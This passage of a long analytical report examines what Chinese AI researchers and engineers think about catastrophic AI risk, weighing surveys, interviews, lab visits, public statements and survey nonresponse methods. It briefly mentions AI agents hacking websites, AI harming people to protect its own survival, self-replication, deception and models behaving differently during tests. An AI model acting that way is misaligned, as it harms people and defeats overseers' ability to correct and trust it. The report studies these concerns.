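The open-science question leaves out weights because Zhang and colleagues' list grouped them with code and data, so readers could mistake the list's average for a view on releasing models. The employer question needs a follow-up about the respondent's main reason, since an engineer at ByteDance might answer no to protect revenue and one at Zhipu might answer yes to win customers. The capability question asks what people believe could happen, not what companies should do, because someone might expect deaths and still favour release if they thought a rival would publish a similar model anyway. People interpret "serious" differently, so pollsters should also ask for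 a probability.

Translators would have to avoid the official phrase *kaiyuan kaifang* (开源开放, "open source and openness"), which Xi used in Shanghai. ASPI traces it to a 2017 policy plan and notes that it covers sharing many kinds of technology, including chip designs, so a Chinese engineer could endorse it without having any opinion on releasing model weights.

The employer question begins with "If regulations allowed it" because the legal position is changing. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. Published models such as K3 would therefore be exempt, but a company might need a licence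 to release its next one. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Companies had to start registering certain transfers on the day of the announcement, a month before the public consultation closed.

Without the opening clause, a fall in support for open release after October 2026 could mean that engineers had become more worried about misuse, or only that they had read the draft rules.

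## Interviews, laboratory visits and public statements

Interviewers and visitors have reached people whom pollsters mostly missed, including engineers at Moonshot and a former researcher at ByteDance. Conversations can also reveal the reasons behind an opinion. But each account covers only a few people, who were chosen by the interviewer or the host company, or who chose to speak publicly. The accounts also seem to contradict one another. Eminent professors sign statements about existential risk, technicians call safety research overrated, and executives insist they care about catastrophe.

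### Academic interviews

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. They asked about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems until the process no longer needs people. The team found seven participants by searching for papers on the subject, eight through workshops at two large machine learning conferences, and the other ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants.

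Twenty of the 25 participants ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, and the views of the other 157 are unknown, so the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 11 to 97 percent. The team also paid little attention to China when recruiting. It counted only five firms as frontier companies (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), so it did not look for engineers at DeepSeek or Alibaba.

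Participants who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion, but the team quotes only one of them, a professor from China. The professor had raised the idea on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and found that people thought it was impossible or years away. These opinions differ, since someone who thinks an explosion is years away may still fear it. Weibo also has a general audience, so the replies are weak evidence of what researchers think. The professor added that Chinese AI companies focus on applications and just want to make money.

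The professor did not share the disbelief, and told the team that companies would try to remove humans from AI research "by all means" and that researchers would become irrelevant. Field and colleagues do not state where the professor works, and the universities they name are all American, so the professor may be a Chinese-educated researcher living abroad and describing the mood in China.

Field and colleagues warn that their limited data makes any international comparison speculative. Participants described scepticism in Germany and the United Kingdom, and the team found the same divide within the United States. Researchers at the leading companies regularly discussed these scenarios at work, while a doctoral student said that academics who raised them risked looking like crackpots. If the interviews show any geographical pattern, it is that people at a few companies around San Francisco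 think differently from almost everyone else, including most Western academics.

A limited search found no interview study devoted to AI practitioners in China. The closest is Di's 2023 comparison of Chinese and American practitioners, described briefly in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies handle AI ethics. The Americans worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality. The Chinese practitioners were more optimistic and saw big data and AI as a way to narrow income gaps between regions.

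The review treats this as a sign that the Chinese practitioners had little awareness of responsible AI. They may instead have been thinking of the gap between rich and poor provinces, a long-standing political concern in China. Either way, the comparison is about fairness and does not show how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The review also notes that Western practitioners are overrepresented in many of the studies it covers.

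### Visits to companies and laboratories

In about May 2026, a group of American and British AI experts and writers spent nine days visiting Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Alibaba's cloud business. A British analyst of Chinese media in the group described the trip in China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*. He warns that the hosts were doing their best to make a good impression, and that the group met only a few people at each company. A Chinese newspaper quoted an anonymous source who called the tour a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas.

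At Moonshot, technicians told the visitors that AI safety research was "overrated". They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence in their models because the company had too little computing power. One was more worried about jobs than about existential risk, and defined artificial general intelligence as the point when AI could do his job as well as he could. People at several other companies also said they concentrated on the practical safety problems of current models.

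The Moonshot technicians argued only that a company with so few chips didn't need to worry about building superintelligence, not that superintelligence would be harmless. That argument gets weaker as the company's models grow, and about two months later Moonshot released the huge Kimi K3.

The same visitors met engineers with more immediate worries about control. A developer who trained AI agents said the main difficulty was stopping them from hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework, drawing on the work of METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. According to China Chatbot, engineers had been working on the problem for months before regulators published their guidance on agents.

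Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, heard more about catastrophe during his two weeks in China that July. He paid for his own flights and hotels, accepted about half a dozen meals from his hosts, and talked with professors, company leaders and ordinary residents. He did not get into some closed meetings between Chinese and foreign experts because the organisers thought people would be more comfortable without a podcaster in the room.

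One large technology company had its general counsel and its heads of marketing, communications and AI security meet Labenz's group. They insisted that they cared about catastrophic risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. They also said the company had an AI agent that read American discussions of AI safety and sent them a daily report. Part of their job is to explain the company to outsiders, so their statement is better evidence of the company's public position than of its engineers' views. The daily report is a little more persuasive, because it takes effort to produce and nobody abroad would have noticed its absence.

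Labenz also spoke with a professor who had published many papers on AI safety. He asked whether, over lunch, colleagues compared their p(doom), slang for the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe. The professor said no and asked, apparently in surprise, whether Americans really did that. The professor's circle didn't read *AI 2027*, a well-known American forecast of how advanced AI might arrive, because its treatment of US–China rivalry made it "too political". So a researcher can spend years on AI safety without ever estimating the probability of catastrophe. If a pollster asked the professor for an estimate, the answer might be an improvised guess.

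Labenz thought established technology companies took safety more seriously than the start-ups, which were racing to catch up. He suggested that the big firms have more to lose and can afford the work. He cited a July 2026 report by Concordia, which reviewed ten major Chinese companies and found that five had recently published a safety evaluation alongside a model, though not with every release. His impression fits what the earlier visitors heard at Moonshot, a start-up.

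The third account from inside a company barely touches on safety. Zhang Chi worked for a year at Seed, the ByteDance division that builds the Doubao models, before becoming an assistant professor at Peking University. In April 2026 he gave a long interview, published by Into Asia as *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*. The interviewer never asked him about catastrophic risk or safety work, so his silence on those subjects isn't evidence of what he thinks about them.

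Zhang does not think that training ever larger models on ever more data will lead to artificial general intelligence, though he expects the results to be very useful. Someone with that opinion has less reason to fear that the next model will escape human control. When asked how many of ByteDance's leaders believed in this route to general intelligence, he gave only his own view. He also said that staff felt pressure to do well on benchmarks, the standard tests that companies use to compare models, because the scores affected their own evaluations. An engineer under that pressure may have little time for safety research, even if they think it is important.

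Zhang's interview also gives a small reason to be cautious about relying on executives' accounts of what their staff believe. He thought the American lead was growing and that the students and colleagues around him would agree. He expected the heads of recently listed companies such as Zhipu and MiniMax to disagree and claim that they were catching up.

### Statements and signatures

Published warnings about extreme risk come mostly from professors and heads of institutes. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, searched in Chinese for phrases such as "general artificial intelligence", "existential risk" and "alignment", and collected statements by officials and leading experts. They looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and do not claim to have covered the field.

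Some Chinese scientists' public statements about AI risk are as stark as those of their American counterparts. Scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. Fang Binxing, a network security specialist, warned that AI systems might harm people to protect their own survival. Zeng compared humanity's position under superintelligence to that of ants under humans. Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua, likened AI to nuclear technology and said it might have been best never to discover uranium.

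Wasil and Durgin describe the Chinese scholars who speak of existential risk as an influential minority, a qualification that gets lost when people quote the statements one by one. They also wanted statements from experts at frontier companies, and their American examples include testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But every person they quote on the Chinese side worked at a university or research institute. Company researchers in China may have said similar things that the search missed, or they may have had fewer reasons to say them publicly.

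Logogram chose Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo for similar reasons. The essay presents them as some of the most vocal Chinese scientists on safety who had received less Western attention than others. Each of them worries about something different:

- Huang signed the 2023 pause letter, although he has since preferred stronger defences to slower progress. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on the security risks of human-level AI, which listed models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine consciousness that escapes control.
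- Zhou, who runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed the "45-degree law", under which safety and capability should improve at the same rate. His laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.
- Zhang Bo, who helped start AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks behave unpredictably, and at that time he dismissed the idea that people might use AI to create weapons.

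These three would all give the same answer if a pollster asked whether AI poses serious risks, but Huang is thinking of a future machine mind, while Zhang Bo was talking about faulty and misused systems that already existed. Zhang Bo also has a financial interest in the subject as chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products.

The essay argues that such warnings are unlikely to be a performance for foreigners, because most of the remarks come from Chinese-language events with Chinese audiences. It suggests that some scientists may speak up partly to join an international elite of farsighted thinkers, especially if their interest is recent and vague. This concern applies less to Huang, who was writing about superhuman machines in 2015, and to Zhou, whose laboratory spends money on the research.

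Some Chinese scientists have gone further and signed joint statements with foreign colleagues. The best known come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Wasil and Durgin name three major Chinese signatories of the 2024 statement: Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of BAAI. The statement warns that unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". It also sets out red lines, including a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. Xue Lan and other senior figures helped draft the statement and spoke the same month on a Beijing panel, which ChinaTalk translated.

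Signing a statement is a stronger commitment than making a remark in a speech, but like a yes in Zeng and Sun's poll, a signature doesn't show how likely the signer thinks the disaster is. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zhang Hongjiang all led academic or state-backed institutions, so their signatures don't show what engineers at the companies would sign.

### Answers to the American calls for a slowdown

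In autumn 2026, Chinese scientists had to respond to a proposal from the heads of rival American companies. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that leading laboratories must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon backed him. China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering" two days later, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

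The first Chinese experts to comment in state media questioned the Americans' motives. Technology analysts interviewed for Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) saw the proposed slowdown as a commercial strategy to protect market dominance, since the companies calling for it were still buying computing power and preparing new models. In the same newspaper, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported other experts' view that supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China.

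These reactions don't imply that AI is safe. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) includes in its headline material an expert's warning that no winner of an AI race can escape its risks. A person could believe both that AI may cause a catastrophe and that Amodei would profit from a pause, as many of his American critics probably do.

The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, suggests another reason for the cool response. The reporter imagines Beijing dealing with a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. Confidence that the state could stop an AI would make loss of control less frightening, although the state's power ends at the border, a limit that also applies to open models.

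The fullest discussion among Chinese scientists took place on 2 December, at a forum that the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology organised with Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore. Gao Wen's rejection of a slowdown made the headlines. According to Kanchwala, he did not want regulators to curb progress over any single worry, but he accepted restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) likewise describes the Chinese researchers as favouring targeted safeguards over a general slowdown.

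Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute on AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace of AI. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with new technology, and called for mandatory reporting of incidents. But aviation regulators have decades of accident records and can ground an aircraft type after a crash, so the comparison is less reassuring for a disaster that would leave no one alive to investigate it.

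Much of the discussion was about recursive self-improvement, the process that would drive an intelligence explosion. The panellists, who were senior Chinese scientists, reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with it. Little more than a year earlier, the professor in Field and colleagues' study had found that people on Weibo thought the idea was impossible or distant. The panellists and the Weibo users are different people, so the contrast doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

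Xue Lan warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. This is a problem for Gao's position, because targeted restrictions depend on identifying a dangerous system before it does harm. If developers can't do that, they have a stronger case for moving slowly with all their most advanced models. In his latest essay, Amodei proposes a speed limit specifically on recursive self-improvement, so he and Gao may agree more on which systems to restrict than on how fast the rest of the industry should go.

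谢's (2026) Xinhua report on the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* ("Experts and scholars gather in Hong Kong to discuss global AI governance"), quotes the welcoming speeches but omits the argument about slowing down, the part of the forum that drew attention abroad.

Chinese scientists disagreed in 2026. In February, China Daily published an interview with Zeng, headlined "Better slow than sorry", in which he explained why safety should be the top priority. Some months earlier, scientists had signed an open letter calling for a temporary "prohibition" on developing superintelligence. Zeng and Gao both advise the government and published their views through mainstream channels, so at least that year a prominent scientist could take either position publicly.

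### Why the accounts differ

Public statements can overstate how many researchers worry about catastrophe, because worried researchers are more likely to speak about it. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 AI researchers are seriously worried about extinction, and that a fifth of them discuss it publicly, compared with one in a hundred of the others. The public would hear from 20 worried researchers and 9 others, so about 69 percent of the speakers would be worried, compared with 10 percent of the profession. Collecting only statements that acknowledge extreme risk, as Wasil and Durgin did, would raise the worried share to 100 percent.

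Company visits distort the picture in other ways. The hosts decide who attends, and visitors tend to meet people who share their interests. The spring group included well-known specialists in language models, and some technicians were eager to discuss technical matters with them. Labenz was interested in safety and went to the launch of a safety research centre at Tsinghua, where he met people who study safety. Some of the differences between the two parties' conclusions may come from their different itineraries.

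Speakers were also answering different questions. The Moonshot technicians discussed whether their own company should study superintelligence, Gao discussed whether China should slow its industry, and the 2024 signatories discussed what could happen within a lifetime. One person could consistently say that extinction is possible, that a start-up with few chips need not study superintelligence, and that an American proposal for a slowdown is a bad idea.

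Age and position probably also matter. Yao, Zhang Bo and Gao are senior scientists whose careers no longer depend on benchmark scores. China Chatbot asks how far Yao and Gao represent the businesses building artificial general intelligence when they speak about it. The question applies equally to Gao's rejection of a slowdown and to Yao's warnings.

### Little worry, or worry that people seldom voice?

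This evidence may mean that engineers in China worry little about catastrophic risk, and that a few senior academics have given foreigners the wrong impression. It could also mean that engineers have much the same worries as their American counterparts but voice them less. If they are holding back, they should express more worry in private or anonymously than in public, and their worry should show in the work they choose. If they are not worried, privacy should make little difference to what they say.

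The Moonshot conversation is the best evidence for the first reading. It was informal; according to China Chatbot, the meetings at Moonshot and Zhipu took place over pizza or fried fish. Technicians who wanted to please Western visitors would have had good reason to praise safety research, but these technicians dismissed it. Official Chinese documents also mention loss of control, so dismissing the subject was not obviously the politically safe answer. Still, these were a few people talking in front of colleagues, and a worried engineer may have kept quiet.

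The anonymous 2023 poll fits the first reading less well. More than a quarter of its large-model practitioners backed some kind of pause, whereas none of the technicians in the visitors' accounts called for one. These practitioners were a small, self-selected group, but their answers suggest that company tours tend to miss engineers who want to slow down.

Policy specialists give the clearest example of holding back. A well-respected Chinese expert told the spring visitors, in a conference room, that safety researchers were concerned that ordinary individuals could now drive progress in frontier models. When the British analyst asked whether that made open release a concern, the expert paused, said no and gave an answer close to the official position. In private conversations on the same trip, the analyst gathered that the people he spoke to thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos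 would be a problem in the wrong hands. At the Shanghai conference in July, an observer writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) noticed officials and academics using "careful language on stage", while smaller sessions discussed how to govern AI agents in more depth.

Researchers outside China are reticent too. Some of Field and colleagues' participants said that Western academics avoid talking about an intelligence explosion because they fear ridicule or losing their funding. If Chinese and Western researchers both keep quiet for professional reasons, there would be a gap between public silence and private worry in both places, and politics would explain only part of the gap in China.

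The growth of safety research in China also counts against the idea that hardly anyone worries. Labenz cites Concordia's database, in which Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose from a couple a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026. He estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce anywhere from 50 to a few hundred a month. The Chinese papers cover topics also familiar from Western research, such as self-replication, deception and models that behave differently during tests.

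But most of this work comes from universities, so it is weak evidence of what company engineers think. Researchers also follow funding and fashion, and by July 2026 China's top leader was calling for faster progress on safeguards against loss of control. A student who writes about deceptive models may be worried about them, or may have noticed that such papers are getting published. Someone could test this by picking papers at random and asking the researchers who wrote them why they chose the subject.

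On present evidence, the first reading better fits the start-up engineers' attitude to superintelligence, and the second better fits academics and policy experts on subjects that touch government policy or US–China rivalry. Neither is a good fit for the engineers who spend their days stopping agents from hacking websites. They are clearly concerned about control, but they may see the agents' behaviour as a bug to fix before the next release, while a safety researcher might see it as an early sign of a much larger danger.

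Engineers may also take the larger danger seriously but regard dealing with it as somebody else's job. In Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, said that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. Labenz formed a similar impression of the start-ups. They reason that if an American model of the same ability has been available for months without causing a disaster, a Chinese equivalent adds little risk.

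An engineer who thinks this way could consider a catastrophe likely from the most advanced American systems and very unlikely from their own. If a visitor asked about safety research at their company, they would probably sound unconcerned. This reasoning, like the similar case for open release, depends on the American lead, which some Chinese companies want to end. Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, committed to building artificial general intelligence. If DeepSeek were first to build it, the company would have no American model to learn from.

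## Who is reached and who is missing

An engineer at DeepSeek appears in a survey's results only if the engineer is on the survey team's list, the invitation arrives, the engineer answers, and the team publishes the answers from China separately. Most people who build AI in China are probably missed at one of these steps, and their views may differ from those of the few who remain.

### Three ways of finding AI researchers

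The 2023 AI Impacts survey, the UCL survey and Zeng and Sun's poll recruited people differently, and each missed different people.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 | Zeng and Sun, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Authors at six leading conferences and journals | Authors of AI preprints | Anyone who saw the link |
| Names on the list | About 21,800 | 165,226 | No list |
| Emails sent | 20,066, of which 18,459 worked | 99,516 | Unknown |
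| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 | 7,595 | Unknown |
| Responses used | 2,778 | 4,260 | 1,032 |
| Reported response rate | 15% | 7.6% | None |

Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 92 percent of the authors on their list, but another 1,607 messages bounced or failed, so about 15 percent of the authors never received an invitation. They are likely to include people who had recently changed jobs, such as a student who left Tsinghua for a start-up, because the address printed on a paper often belongs to a former university.

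UCL's looser list of preprint authors should include some engineers at Chinese companies, since these companies often describe new models in preprints. Even so, 77 percent of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that researchers will become harder to hear from as the field moves into companies with reasons for secrecy. They also note that everyone on their list had published in English, so it leaves out people who write only in Chinese.

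Neither list contains engineers who don't publish, such as those who prepare training data, keep the computing clusters running or test models before release. Some of them may know more than a professor about how models misbehave. Zeng and Sun's link could reach them, but a developer whose friends had no interest in AI ethics was unlikely to see it. The team also had no easy way to check anonymous respondents' jobs.

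A panel of specialists can include almost no one from China. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see the group's results between rounds. Of the 211 participants whose region the study records, 17 came from all of Asia. Of the 227 whose employer it records, nine worked at a frontier AI company. Nearly all the participants had spent at least two years working on AI risk, so the study was not meant to capture the views of ordinary engineers.

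### Invitations and response rates

The response rates of 15 percent for AI Impacts and 7.6 percent for UCL are not directly comparable. The AI Impacts figure counts people who answered at least one question, while UCL's counts everyone who started the questionnaire. In the UCL survey, 5,318 people, or 5.3 percent of those emailed, finished, and the team analysed 4,260 of their responses, or 4.3 percent. In the AI Impacts survey, 14 percent of those with working addresses finished, a completion rate about 2.6 times UCL's.

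Payment explains part of the gap in response rates. Grace and colleagues first offered $50 to one random group of about a thousand researchers and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The team also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders, while UCL paid nothing and sent two.

Payment is harder to arrange across borders. The invitation warned that participants in some countries could only have the $50 sent to charity, because the payment company did not allow them to receive it. Grace and colleagues do not list those countries. A researcher in China might also have hesitated at the opening page of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which stated that the data would go to the United States.

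Response rates may also be falling. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of a further survey in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that tens of thousands of people did not respond to that survey. If that means at least 20,000 people, the response rate was at most about 7 percent, half the 2023 rate.

### Who counts as Chinese

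Region of study, country of study, place of work and nationality each define a different group of people, as the table shows.

| Person | First degree in Asia | First degree in China | Works in China | Chinese national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua graduate at Google in California | Yes | Yes | No | Usually |
| Delhi graduate at Google in California | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chinese citizen with a British degree, at Alibaba in Hangzhou | No | No | Yes | Yes |
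| Tsinghua graduate at Moonshot in Beijing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| South Korean who studied in Beijing and works in Seoul | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The choice of definition matters because so many Chinese-educated researchers work abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*) used a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, one of the conferences on the AI Impacts list. Of the authors with a first degree from China, 56 percent studied or worked at American institutions and 37 percent at Chinese ones. A random sample of these authors would have included about three people at American institutions for every two at Chinese ones.

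An average for the whole group can therefore hide large differences. Suppose 60 percent of the Chinese-educated researchers at American institutions feared losing control of AI, compared with 30 percent of those at Chinese institutions and 45 percent of those elsewhere. The overall average would be 48 percent, well away from the figure for either of the two larger subgroups.

The mix of Chinese-educated researchers working in China and abroad also changes over time. By NeurIPS 2022, Chinese-educated researchers made up nearly half of the authors, and the share of all authors at Chinese institutions had risen from 11 to 28 percent. If almost everyone at those institutions had studied in China, more than half of the Chinese-educated authors worked there by then. The survey answers of Chinese-educated researchers might therefore have changed between 2016 and 2023 because more of them lived in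 China, even if no individual changed their mind.

Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 Chinese-educated researchers in the sample who were at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, so even a few returnees can matter a great deal to the industry. Growth at Chinese institutions seems to come more from people who never left China.

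Few foreign researchers planned to move to China, at least in the past. GovAI's *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*, an older survey of more than 500 people who published at machine learning conferences, found that 10 percent saw a better than one-in-four chance of moving to China within three years. Nearly 60 percent of those outside the United States saw the same chance of moving to the United States. Most researchers in China are therefore probably Chinese nationals, but Chinese nationals also do research in many other countries.

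Sheehan and Zhuang call the country of a researcher's first degree a "rough proxy" for origin. They classify institutions by headquarters location, so a researcher in an American company's Beijing laboratory counts as working at an American institution. This works for studying which country benefits from the talent, but less well for studying political pressure, because the researcher in Beijing lives under Chinese law.

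Even accounts of the same survey can define a group differently. Grace and colleagues write that "people in Asia" were 84 percent as likely to respond as the average person on the list. AI Impacts gives the same figure in its FAQ for people who did their undergraduate study in Asia. A Tsinghua graduate working at Google in the US belongs only to the second group.

### What 300 answers can show

Of the three, only the UCL survey has a published count of respondents by country of work. About 300 worked in China, so the margin of error on an evenly split question is about 6 points, which is small enough to tell a divided group from one with a clear majority.

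Rare answers are harder to measure among these 300 people. In the whole UCL sample, 3.4 percent named existential risk as their main worry. If researchers in China shared that worry at the same rate, a random sample of 300 would include about 10 people who named it, and usually between 4 and 16. If their true rate were 1.5 times as high, the sample would include about 15, which is still within that range. A rate twice as high would give about 20, which would probably stand out. The survey could therefore miss a real difference between researchers in China and those elsewhere.

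Splitting the respondents in China by employer makes the estimates even less precise. If 23 percent of them worked in companies or government, as in the whole sample, that group would have about 70 people and a margin of error of 12 percentage points on an evenly split question. The figures would be least precise for the engineers whose views are hardest to find.

These margins also take no account of the roughly 95 percent of people invited worldwide who did not finish the questionnaire.

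### When most people do not answer

Economists have a way to calculate how wrong a survey could be because of people who did not respond. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply it to American election polls. Let *r* be the share of people who respond and *m* the share of respondents who give a certain answer. Respondents who gave that answer make up *m* × *r* of everyone invited. The others could all have given a different answer, or they could all have given the same one. The true share must therefore lie between

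lowest = *m* × *r*

highest = *m* × *r* + (1 − *r*)

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 58 percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, assuming that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives. The response rate was 15 percent, so the share of everyone invited who held this view could be anywhere from about 9 percent, if no nonrespondents held it (0.58 × 0.15), to about 94 percent, if all of them did (0.09 + 0.85). The usual margin of error, about 2 points, doesn't account for nonresponse.

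The width of that range equals the share who did not respond, however many people the team invites. Ten times as many respondents at the same response rate would still leave a range of 85 points. The range is even wider for election polls. Dominitz and Manski discuss a 2024 New York Times poll that reached 1,532 voters after calling more than 113,000. The newspaper reported a margin of error of 2.8 points, but the response rate was 1.4 percent, so we can learn almost nothing from the poll without assumptions about the other voters.

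Nobody really thinks the true figure is 9 or 94 percent, because either would require respondents and everyone else to be extraordinarily different. The calculation is more useful for showing how large a difference would change a conclusion. If *q* is the share of non-respondents who would give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, the true share is

0.15 × 0.58 + 0.85 × *q*

This falls below half when *q* is below about 49 percent. The finding that most researchers see at least a 5 percent chance would therefore be false if non-respondents were only about 10 points less likely than respondents to say so. If the two groups differed by at most 20 points, the true share would be between about 41 and 75 percent. The 20-point limit is an assumption that readers may dispute.

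Zeng and Sun's survey used an open link, so its response rate, *r*, is unknown and even the worst-case range can't be calculated. AI Impacts has the same problem with people who were never on a conference list. If the list covered a quarter of the people who build AI, the respondents would be less than 4 percent of that wider group, and the possible range would run from 2 to 98 percent.

### How AI Impacts checked for bias

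Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, using what public information they could find on gender, region, citations, PhD start year, and whether each person worked in industry or academia. People in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66 percent as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely as the average to respond.

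Differences like these matter only if the groups also think differently. Among respondents, 59 percent of authors with at least 1,000 citations gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of everyone, so the shortage of well-cited authors hardly affects the result. The shortage of Asian researchers doesn't change the overall figures much either. Asian-educated people made up 39 percent of the 2023 respondents to the main timing question, and would be about 46 percent of the list if they were 84 percent as likely as average to respond. Even if they differed from everyone else by 10 points on a question, correcting the mix would change the overall result by less than 1 point.

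AI Impacts argues in the FAQ that this correction would make the survey's conclusions slightly more alarming, because Asian-educated respondents gave earlier dates for HLMI and a higher median chance of extinction. That holds if the Asian-educated people who answered think like those who didn't. The check compares only public characteristics, so it can't show whether an unworried engineer in Shanghai is less likely to respond than a worried colleague.

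Grace also calculated the median for respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and it was still 5 percent. This is good evidence that committed activists did not produce that figure. It does not show whether people who distrust foreign researchers, or who find such questions silly, declined to take part.

People also dropped out too rarely to change the median. About 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the end. Grace calculates that if the least worried 5 percent had left early and another 5 percent had skipped the question, the median would still be 5 percent. Dominitz and Manski use the same worst-case reasoning.

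In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part why they did so. Only 12 answered, and two of them said that one reason was to prevent harm they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. Someone who declines for that reason is probably less worried about extinction than most. Safety researchers, by contrast, are often keen to take part, although Grace thinks there are too few of them to matter.

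*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that such surveys overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Scientific American criticised the AI Impacts sample for leaning towards alarm. Both criticisms could be right, because people who expect human-level AI may be more likely to fear it, as they were in the UCL survey, so a sample with too many optimists about progress could look more worried.

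None of these checks is specific to researchers in China. The 2023 sample may include several hundred of them. If 28 percent of the working addresses belonged to people at Chinese institutions, the same share as at NeurIPS 2022, that would be about 5,200 people. If they responded at 84 percent of the average rate, about 650 would have answered. Comparing respondents with non-respondents in that group would be more informative about China than comparing them across the whole list.

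### What better surveys would cost

The simplest improvement would be to survey a random sample from a list of authors who work at institutions in China. A margin of error of 5 points on an evenly split question requires about 384 answers. The team would have to email about 2,600 people at a response rate of 15 percent, or about 8,900 at UCL's 4.3 percent. The AI Impacts list has only an estimated 5,200 people from Chinese institutions, so the lower response rate would require a broader list, such as UCL's. Author lists would still miss engineers who don't publish. Companies could supply lists of their staff, but they would then know who had been invited.

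A Chinese-language questionnaire would reach people who read English slowly or dislike answering in it. Translation costs little, but it can change what a question means. A team could test for this by randomly giving half its respondents in China the Chinese version and the other half the English one. With 300 respondents, the results from each version would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so the team could detect only differences larger than about 11 points.

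A local host could make both the invitation and the questions more credible. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers on public surveys about AI and found that 11 had no author from the countries they studied and 38 had no feedback from participants during the design stage. It recommends designing surveys with the people concerned. Some international work already has Chinese partners. For example, Elsevier and a Chinese association for science policy research jointly reported a survey of more than 3,200 scientists in 113 countries (Yicai Global, *China Is Making Most Effective Use of AI in Research*), but it asked about using AI in research, not its dangers.

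An institute that hosts a study may want a say in the questions or the publication of the results, and its contacts may share its interests. The organisations that invited Zeng and Sun's honours group helped with access but invited only people they had already honoured.

Paying people raises response rates, but paying 384 respondents $50 each costs about $19,000, and $50 may not be enough to persuade a well-paid engineer. Payment also requires some form of identification. Corvino and Li's student respondents had to give their WeChat IDs to receive a few yuan. Students may accept that for a poll, but an engineer answering questions about loss of control may be much less willing to.

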